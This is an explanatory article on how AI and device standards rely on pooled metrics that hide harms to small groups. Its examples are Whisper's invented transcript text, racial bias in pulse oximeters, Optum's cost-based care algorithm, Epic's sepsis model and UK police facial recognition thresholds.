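# Technical Standards for AI and Their Effects on Particular People in Particular Settings

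## What AI standards measure and what an average hides

A technical standard is a document, approved by a recognised standards body, that sets out requirements, methods or vocabulary for common use. Manufacturers have long built plugs and toys to standards. Governments and standards bodies are now extending the practice to artificial intelligence (AI), so that a developer can test a system once, by common measures, and supply it to many customers. Those customers serve people who vary much more than the test conditions do. A speech recogniser that scores well on clear recordings may be used in a call centre or on a stroke ward, where a mistake can end up in a patient's notes. A common measure may not register that kind of harm to a particular person in a particular setting.

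### Who writes the measures and who applies them

The International Electrotechnical Commission, one of the main international standards bodies, defines a standard in its online vocabulary, Electropedia (*standard*, 2013), as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" and meant for repeated use. These bodies are private associations. Experts from companies, research institutes and public agencies join through a national body, and their employers pay the membership fees, according to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024). Industry supplies the largest group of participants at the International Organization for Standardization. Companies contribute technical knowledge, and they also help write requirements that they will later have to meet.

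A benchmark is less formal than a standard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a community of researchers adopts to compare models. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, usually a single number. Nobody has to approve a benchmark. A university group or a company publishes one, and it gains authority as other developers report their scores on it.

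Conformity assessment means checking whether a system meets its requirements. Electropedia includes testing, inspection and certification under the term. The organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, called the provider, can often do the checking itself. BSI, the British standards body, also allows for checks by a second party, such as a customer, or a third party, such as an independent laboratory.

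A process standard lists steps that an organisation must take, such as keeping a record of risks, but doesn't specify the result. A performance standard sets a measurable result, usually with a pass mark, such as no more than five wrong words in a hundred on a named set of recordings. A company can follow every step of a process standard and still sell a poor speech recogniser. A performance standard rules that out, but only if its metric captures what users need.

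There are still good reasons to want standards. A hospital choosing between two products can compare them only if both makers ran the same test. Common tests are also cheap, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can run them regularly while they build a model. For a company, a standard turns a vague legal duty to be accurate into a list of things to do. Under European Union laws such as the AI Act, a product that meets certain standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Standards also help inspectors, because an authority will struggle to penalise a company whose system is not accurate enough in some general sense, but can act with much more confidence when the system misses a published figure.

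### An average over 10,000 people

Suppose that an automated system judges 10,000 people, and that 300 of them belong to a group on which it does badly.

| Group | People | Error rate | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large group | 9,700 | 2% | 194 |
| Small group | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2.84% | 284 |

Overall accuracy is 97.2%, although the system misjudges nearly a third of the small group. An aggregate metric combines everyone's results into one number and weights each group by its size, so the 300 people's results account for only 3% of the score. If the system misjudged all of them, its overall accuracy would still be just over 95%.

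The weighting also affects what developers choose to work on. Halving the error rate in the large group would remove 97 errors, while eliminating every error in the small group would remove 90. If a company can afford only one of these projects and has a published accuracy figure to defend, it does better to reduce errors in the large group, which it already serves well.

The usual remedy is a disaggregated metric, which reports the error rate separately for each group. Here it would reveal the 30%, but only if the testers had named the group in advance and recorded who belonged to it. If the 300 are people who pause for a long time when they speak, and the testers recorded only age and sex, the 90 errors will be scattered across the age and sex groups and may not stand out in any of them.

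Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. With 300 people, an observed error rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 35%. With 20 people, the interval is about 15% to 52%, too wide to distinguish a mediocre system from one that is wrong half the time. Each further split makes the groups smaller and the intervals wider. Testers must also decide which error rate to compare, and fairness measures can conflict, as Amsterdam found when it tested a welfare fraud model. Some people aren't described by any group on the list. An eighty-year-old who has had a stroke and speaks English as a second language may fare far worse than the average for old people or for stroke patients.

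### What word error rate counts

An average can also run over errors of very unequal gravity. Word error rate, the standard metric for speech recognition, is a clear case. Testers line up the machine's transcript with one that a person has made, and count the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N). *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, uses this form:

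WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a transcript of the nine-word instruction "Do not take this medicine with your other tablets" leaves out "your", its word error rate is one ninth, or 11%, and the patient is safe. Leaving out "not" gives the same error rate but reverses the instruction, which could harm the patient.

In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that word error rate can be low when a message's meaning is reversed and high when it is intact. They deleted one "not" from each of four short messages. The word error rate was 5.3% every time, whether the deletion reversed someone's reason for picking a flight or whether a colleague would attend a meeting. They then added "um", repeated words and a drawn-out "really" to a harmless remark about a show. Its word error rate reached 37.9%, seven times as high, although the time of the show and the speaker's question were intact. Lu and colleagues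 wrote these examples to promote their own metric, but the calculated error rates don't depend on that metric's merits.

Research on medical conversations provides similar evidence. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) studied 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' remarks, some from live follow-up calls after cataract surgery and some from mock consultations with a family doctor. Two clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their judgements poorly, as did newer metrics that compare meaning, though some of these did slightly better. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, a company that runs such calls. The researchers deliberately included many bad transcripts, so the study doesn't estimate how often dangerous errors occur.

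The clinicians agreed with each other on only 79% of cases, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. Anyone can recompute word error rate and get the same answer, whereas rating an error's seriousness takes judgement, which helps explain why word error rate is still used. *MedWER* (2026) offers a compromise, a separate error rate for the words on a fixed public list of medical terms. These terms make up 2.7% of the words in one set of mock consultations, so a transcript that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a word error rate of about 2.7%, which most buyers would take for excellent. *Beyond WER* adds a count of consultations in which a clinically relevant "no" is wrongly added or dropped, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". Both measures have the same limit as disaggregation, because someone has to decide beforehand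 which errors to count separately.

### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022 and that was more accurate than its competitors. In the spring of 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through it for their study *Careless Whisper*, published in 2024. The clips came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. They ran the clips twice, looked for transcripts that changed between runs and were longer than the human transcript, and checked these by hand.

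In 187 clips, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller" to the transcript. The researchers counted 312 such transcripts across the two runs. They classed 38% as harmful because the added text contained violence, made-up facts about people such as names or illnesses, or a false source such as a web address. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed added text that was identical in both runs.

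Added words count as insertions, so they raise the word error rate, but no more than an equal number of garbled words would. A reader can often work out what a garbled word should have been, as Koenecke and colleagues point out, whereas an invented sentence reads like something the speaker said.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips of people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips of the control group, a modest gap that persisted when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits. In a statistical model of which clips contained invented text, the share of the clip without speech was a more reliable predictor than aphasia, so people without aphasia who pause a lot could face the same risk. The study provides little evidence about race because it had 390 white participants but only 27 African American participants and 20 others, whom the researchers merged into one category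 to protect their privacy. By its estimates, the odds of invented text for African American speakers could be anywhere from about a third to twice those for white speakers.

A single word error rate for all the clips would also have given the speakers with aphasia less weight, because the metric divides by the number of words and people who struggle to produce words contribute fewer of them. These speakers supplied 23 of the nearly 40 hours of sound but only about a third of the words, averaging 12 words a clip against 16 for the control group. An average for the group also hides differences between its members. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), a Dutch study with a different recogniser, reported word error rates for people with aphasia that averaged 24.5% and ranged from 1.3% to 54.9%.

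These results describe software from 2023, and much has changed since. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips that December, 12 still produced invented text. OpenAI reports that a newer transcription model produced about 90% fewer inventions than Whisper v2 in its own test with background noise and silence. Other companies' models seem to have the same fault. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), general-purpose audio models from Google and Microsoft, among others, supplied words for a recording with no discernible speech. Koenecke and colleagues had believed the fault was OpenAI's alone because they found no inventions when they ran the same clips through five rival services, but they had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them.

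Whisper remains in wide use. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, and found that it produced words on 26 of 42 clips of plain room noise. A variant that other developers had trained to stay silent produced words on only 7 of those clips, but it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, against 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli's own best version improved on large-v3 in both respects but still produced words for almost half of a set of real recordings without a voice.

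Word error rate cannot measure this failure, because the correct transcript of silence has no words and the formula would divide by zero. The choice of recordings matters as much. When Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips that made large-v3 loop or produce words without speech, the yield was 54.7% in a collection of noisy YouTube audio and 0.01% in one of carefully selected read speech. A benchmark built from that kind of read speech would make the problem seem almost nonexistent.

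Speech recognition systems now transcribe ordinary speech very accurately on average. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best system gets about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech. The best systems of 2005 got 20% to 30% wrong in spontaneous speech. People with aphasia have gained less. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four systems on their speech, in which the best had a median word error rate of about 21%. The recordings differ, so the comparison is rough, but that rate is close to the 2005 rate for other speakers.

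None of these figures measures what happens when a transcript is used outside research. Koenecke and colleagues judged what the invented text could do, but their recordings were research interviews, so they could not observe what happens when such a transcript reaches an employer or a doctor. Readers of an accuracy figure for a medical device or a police camera likewise need to know what the testers measured, on whom, and at what setting, including the threshold, which is the score above which an output counts as a match or an alarm. They also need to know what happened to people once the system was in use.

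## Medical tools that met their targets and failed some patients

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It is a sensor, not an AI system, but an international standard sets a pass mark for it. Doctors found that oximeters in routine use misled them more often about Black patients than about white ones. Hospitals have since had related problems with two pieces of predictive software, one that picks patients for extra care and one that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

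### The pooled error in the oximeter standard

An oximeter shines light through the finger and uses the light that gets through to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Measuring the true percentage requires a sample of arterial blood. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also affects the light. Adjusting for this would have reduced the problem, but manufacturers tended to test and calibrate oximeters on light-skinned people and treat those readings as the norm, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Equity in Medical Devices* (2023), an independent review for the UK government.

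The standard, ISO 80601-2-61, judges accuracy by a root-mean-square error, written A<sub>rms</sub>. Testers lower the oxygen in volunteers' blood in steps, note the oximeter's reading (SpO₂) each time they draw arterial blood (SaO₂), and calculate:

A<sub>rms</sub> = √( mean of (SpO₂ − SaO₂)² )

The mean covers every pair of readings from every volunteer. Under the 2017 edition of the standard, a device passed if this figure was 4 percentage points or less, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the limit at 3 points for ordinary fingertip devices. According to *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024), both the standard and the FDA called for tests on at least ten healthy people, and the FDA also wanted at least two of them, or 15% if that was more, to be "darkly pigmented", a term it did not define.

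A device could pass under these rules while being much less accurate for some people than for others. Suppose a manufacturer takes the same number of readings from each of ten people, and the device is 2 points out in the eight with lighter skin. It could be 8 points out in the other two and still pass at exactly 4, because √((8 × 2² + 2 × 8²) / 10) = 4. Under the FDA's limit, it could be 5.4 points out in those two. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, which can affect the patient's care. A reading 8 points too low may lead to unnecessary oxygen treatment, while one 8 points too high shows 94% when the true level is 86%, and a doctor may send the patient home.

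In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. At their own hospital, when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which would reassure most clinicians, the true value was below 88% in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed the gap. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

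Those patients were sick enough to need arterial blood tests, and the records gave their race, which is a rough guide to skin colour. The finding has still held up in other wards. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that hidden low oxygen was more common among Black patients than white patients in general care. It also tested the obvious fix of checking the oximeter against one blood sample and trusting it from then on. When the two had recently agreed, a later normal reading gave some reassurance for white patients but less for Black patients.

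Not every device has the problem. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of a single oximeter, with more than 10,000 data points, and found only one statistically significant difference between dark and light skin, of 0.28 points. The technology can therefore work across skin tones, and buyers could avoid the worse models if they knew which ones they were, but they can't learn that from the pooled figure.

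Evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. The research review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too little evidence for firm conclusions about differences in clinical harm, although patients with undetected low oxygen generally did worse than those without it. The Department of Health and Social Care's reviewers found American studies linking the inaccuracy to delayed treatment and deaths among Black patients, but no studies showing that it had affected care in the National Health Service (NHS).

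### The rules after 2020

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could evidently comply without testing many people with very dark skin. Leeb and colleagues tested 11 popular fingertip oximeters on 34 volunteers. Five of the devices had an error above 3 points, including two of the four that the FDA had cleared for sale. Each device's test group included enough darkly pigmented people to satisfy the FDA when staff judged skin colour by eye against a printed chart, but nine of the 11 groups had too few when staff used a spectrophotometer and a published cut-off for dark skin. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is open to dispute.

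Many oximeter manufacturers gave no sign of having tested their devices on a diverse group of people. The FDA publishes a summary when it clears an oximeter, and a study reported in the trade magazine Sleep Review found that only 25% of the summaries issued since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA had advised diverse testing since 2013 but did not require it.

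FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance issued in January, recommends much stricter tests, with at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 pairs of readings. Testers would sort the volunteers into three groups using the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, with at least a quarter of them in each group. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument. The pooled error would have to be below 3 points. The difference in average error between any two groups would have to be below 1.5 points when true oxygen is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The imaginary device that was 2 points out in some people and 8 in others would fail these tests.

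The guidance is non-binding even when final, and in April 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft that was not for implementation. That same month, more than five years after the Michigan findings, ISO replaced the 2017 edition of its oximeter standard with a third edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). The new edition raises the number of volunteers, calls for equal contributions across the range of skin pigmentation and lowers the maximum pooled error. It also adds a disaggregated measure by requiring manufacturers to determine "differential bias", which is how far a person's average error depends on a factor such as pigmentation.

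People still disagree about how strict that measure should be. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders* that companies and other interested parties asked the FDA to align its guidance with the ISO revision and to justify the larger sample. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) shows how much the strictness matters. It tested 34 oximeters, with 24 volunteers for each, against the old rules and the expected new ones.

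| Rules | Oximeters that passed, of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, as expected in the revision | 21 |
| FDA, as expected in the new guidance | 1 |

Only one device passed under the FDA's criteria, which probably reflects the small sample as much as the devices themselves. A manufacturer has to show with statistical confidence that the groups differ by less than the limit. That is hard with 24 people, and more devices passed when the researchers used larger groups. Eighteen could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the analysis included. Large samples are expensive, but without them the result of a test for differences between groups depends partly on chance. Eleven of the 34 devices did read higher, relative to the true value, in people with darker fingers.

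Even the stricter tests use healthy adults lying still in a laboratory. The UK reviewers wanted manufacturers to also test devices on critically ill people with poor circulation, and in the places where people will use them, such as at home or in intensive care. They also advised clinicians to watch the trend in a patient's readings instead of acting on a fixed cut-off. The UK government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in March 2024, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK government backs all recommendations made following review of bias*.

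Eight of the 18 concern AI. The reviewers argued that bias can enter an AI device when developers choose which health problem to work on, select data, define the outcome, build and test the algorithm, or monitor the device in use. An oximeter estimates blood oxygen, which has an agreed definition and can be measured with a blood test. Developers of predictive software, by contrast, have to choose which outcome to predict, and a poor choice can harm patients even when the predictions are accurate for every group.

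### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments. Places are limited, so they use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product of this kind, which news reports identified as the health services company Optum's. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

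The software uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past spending, to predict how much a patient's care will cost the following year. It does not use race. The hospital then uses the predicted cost as a proxy for how much help the patient needs. This makes some sense, because sick people generally cost more and claims data are plentiful and tidy.

Suppose two people each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. The first sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The second lives far from the clinic and can't easily take time off work, and their care costs $9,000. Even if a model predicts both costs exactly, a programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 will admit the first person and turn away the second, who is just as ill and has more trouble getting care.

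Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern between racial groups. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. The software's scores reflected this difference in spending. Among patients at the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

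Reporting accuracy by race would not have revealed this problem if testers had checked the software only against its own target, cost. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same amount, so the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem because they could also compare the scores with patients' health records. The software would have passed a standard that required developers to report accuracy by race but not to examine what the software was predicting.

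The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that raised the share of Black patients above the automatic threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. The simulation measures how far the actual share fell below what it should have been, but its result is sometimes quoted as the effect of retraining the software on a different target. Retraining had a smaller effect: when the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

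Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Optum said publicly that the cost prediction was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use in choosing patients. A careful hospital might use the score that way, but this hospital automatically referred people above the threshold, and the researchers found that doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

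A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. The count also gives mild asthma the same weight as advanced heart failure. The study did not track what happened to the patients who missed out. It does show that the choice of target can matter more to patients than any improvement in how accurately the software predicts it. Developers usually make that choice early, and measuring accuracy does not test whether it was a good one.

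### The Epic sepsis model in a new hospital

Doctors want to catch sepsis early because patients do better when antibiotics start sooner. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, built a sepsis warning model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes from vital signs, test results and other entries in the record, and hospitals can set it to send an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

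Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had not published the underlying work, and outsiders could not check it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

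They also looked at what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended. Their counts follow.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases, a measure called sensitivity, yet it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. If each patient triggered only one alert, staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis that occurred within the next four hours. Nurses and doctors who receive that many false alarms learn to ignore them.

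Overall accuracy would be a useless guide here because few patients have sepsis. By these counts, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a model that never sent an alert would have classified about 93% correctly. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 843 cases that the model correctly flagged. In the others they had already acted, so the alert would have added little.

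Epic replied that the researchers had tested the model hypothetically, without the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before turning on the alerts. This objection has some merit, because a hospital can choose a different threshold, decide who receives the alerts and exclude wards where they are not useful. But changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, and it cannot change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

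A trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital system is a better argument for the model. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned about 600 patients to two groups and showed staff the Epic sepsis alerts for only one of them. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts, which also went to pharmacists, and 3.0 hours without them. A mediocre predictor can evidently do some good when a hospital sets up an effective response to its alerts, at least in an emergency department, where patients arrive undiagnosed.

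Later work suggests why the developer's figures looked better than Michigan's. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays at the same university, counting its scores up to different points in each stay. The AUC was 0.87 over the entire stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. All three figures are correct, but a buyer who wants an early warning needs the last one and is most likely to see something like the first.

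Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the score less dependent on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but local training means that two hospitals with the same product may have models that behave differently, so a good result at one is weaker evidence for the other than it used to be.

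### Checking a model where it will be used

As a remedy, researchers most often propose local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it. The hospital first runs the model for some weeks or months while hiding its scores from everyone treating patients. Staff then compare the scores with what happened, ideally by reading a sample of records as well as counting billing codes. They choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than the wards can handle, and check how many cases the model misses in each group of patients. The Obermeyer study suggests also comparing the scores with a measure of need that the developer did not train the model to predict.

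One such test is not enough, because patients and practices change. When COVID-19 reached the United States, the share of patients who triggered Epic sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. But monitoring accuracy alone can mislead. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. An effective model can therefore appear to get worse, so a hospital needs to track antibiotic use and deaths as well as the accuracy of the score.

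Health bodies now ask for much of this but mostly don't require it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It calls on hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and bias and to keep monitoring their quality after deployment. In the same month, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule has required health providers who receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The product in the Obermeyer study did not use race, so a hospital that looked only for race among the inputs would have missed the bias.

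Another federal rule has required suppliers of certified health records software to tell hospitals how they developed and tested the predictive models they supply, including any outside validation. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing that requirement on the grounds that it burdens industry. Without this information, a hospital can still run its own tests but will struggle to find out what a model was trained to predict.

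In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care's reviewers recommended that manufacturers publish regular audits of how their AI devices perform, including an assessment of bias, and that regulators require them to report how diverse their training data are. They also wanted the NHS to write a minimum standard for equity into its contracts, which suppliers would find harder to ignore than guidance because the NHS is their largest customer.

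Standards bodies have started to address these failures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a proposed international specification, ISO/IEC TS 26312, on bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. It would cover how they buy, introduce and monitor such systems, so it is aimed at hospitals as well as developers. It defines bias broadly, including both models that are less accurate for a demographic group and models with a "differential impact" that may unfairly disadvantage one. A model that predicts cost equally well for everyone could still meet the second part of this definition. But in February 2026 national bodies were only voting on whether to begin the project, and a finished document normally takes years.

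The strongest objection to local validation is that small hospitals can't afford it. They may have no data scientist, and checking old records to confirm cases of sepsis takes nurses away from patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of the hospitals in a national survey used predictive models, mostly from their records supplier. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have made these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals have the least protection.

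Money would not solve the whole problem, because a hospital may have too few patients to measure how well a model works for each group. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would see about 140 cases. If the model caught 46 of them, or 33%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 41%, which is narrow enough to show that the model is poor. But if 14 of the 140 patients were Black and the model caught five of their cases, the interval for them would run from about 16% to 61%. The hospital could have done everything asked of it and still not know whether the model worked worse for Black patients.

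Small hospitals could pool their results, or a regional body could test a model for several similar hospitals at once. In 2024 Epic released free software that helps hospitals calculate and display a model's performance. This reduces the programming, but hospitals must still confirm which patients had sepsis. Pooling brings back some of the problem with averages, since a model may work well across a region but badly in one hospital with unusual patients. It would still be far better than relying on the developer's figure. The cost of testing is also a reason to have suppliers do more of it, since they can spread the expense across every hospital that pays to use the model.

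## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of an independent test it commissioned that police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The software scores how alike two faces are. As with the sepsis alerts, someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a match, and a setting that rarely produces false matches for white men may often produce them for Black women.

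### How a search of custody photographs works

The picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, may come from a security camera, a phone, a video doorbell or social media. An investigator sends it to a trained operator, who uses facial recognition software to compare it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database, which is shared by forces across the UK. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those with the highest scores as a candidate list.

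The length of the list depends on the maximum number of candidates and on the threshold, the lowest score a photograph can have and still appear. Without a threshold, the software fills the list every time, even if the suspect has never been in custody. A high threshold allows it to return an empty list, which is the correct result for such a suspect.

The operator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer also reviews it and looks for other evidence, such as whether the person was in the area. Police rules allow officers to use a match as intelligence to guide an investigation, but not as proof of identity.

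Testers measure two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photograph. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that return at least one candidate. If testers run 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database and 20 of those searches return a candidate, this rate is 2%. Raising the threshold tends to lower both rates.

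The false positive rate counts searches, not wrong faces, so a search that returns one wrong face counts the same as a search that returns fifty. A search that returns the right person along with several wrong ones isn't counted, because the right person was in the database, even though an officer might pursue any of the wrong ones. The risk from a false match falls on someone whose old custody photograph happens to look similar and not, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out, on the stranger in the probe image.

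### The test of the Police National Database software

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that police were using, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, some from agencies that supply actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets, a youth organisation. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies and pictures from phones and ordinary cameras.

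The laboratory added a portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, chosen to include about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in this database and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait was not.

With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, it produced no false positives and found the right person 91.9% of the time. At 0.8, the false positive rates differed widely between groups.

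| Group | False positive identification rate at 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 12 to 20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30 to 41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, 900 of them for white people and 100 for Black people. The average false positive rate is:

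0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 5.5% ≈ 0.59%

The overall false positive rate is about 15 times the rate for white people and roughly a ninth of the rate for Black people, so it describes neither group. The force should expect about six false positives, and on average more than nine in ten of them would come from the 100 searches for Black people.

The 5.5% false positive rate for Black people is an average of two very different rates, 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Splitting the results by ethnicity alone would have overstated the problem for Black men and understated it for Black women. The 1.5% rate for men also combines very different rates. White men and Black men had very few false positives, so most of those among men must have come from men of other ethnicities. The published rates and group sizes imply a rate of roughly 5% to 6% for Asian men, assuming that every volunteer supplied a similar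 number of photographs.

These rates are imprecise. The rate for white people corresponds to no more than one or two false positives in the whole test, so one more could greatly change the claimed hundredfold difference between groups. Each volunteer also supplied about ten photographs, so a few Black women who closely resembled people in the database could account for many of the false positives in their group. Still, the laboratory found the differences statistically significant, and there is little reason to doubt their direction.

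A threshold of 0.9 removed the false positives, but some differences between ethnic groups remained. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A lower rate may benefit a guilty person, but it is a disadvantage when police use these searches to identify missing or dead people.

The real database also holds more than 100 times as many photographs as the test database, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If every photograph carried the same chance, the 0.04% rate for white people would rise to about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people. But it shows why the laboratory's rates are better for comparing groups than for predicting how often police searches go wrong.

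### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct how police responded to the bias. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

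The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces said "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The two percentages don't measure how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of correct matches. If the same was true of police searches, most of the matches forces lost were probably wrong. But a still from a security camera is usually much worse than a volunteer's photograph, and a poor image lowers the scores of correct matches too, so forces may have lost many genuine leads.

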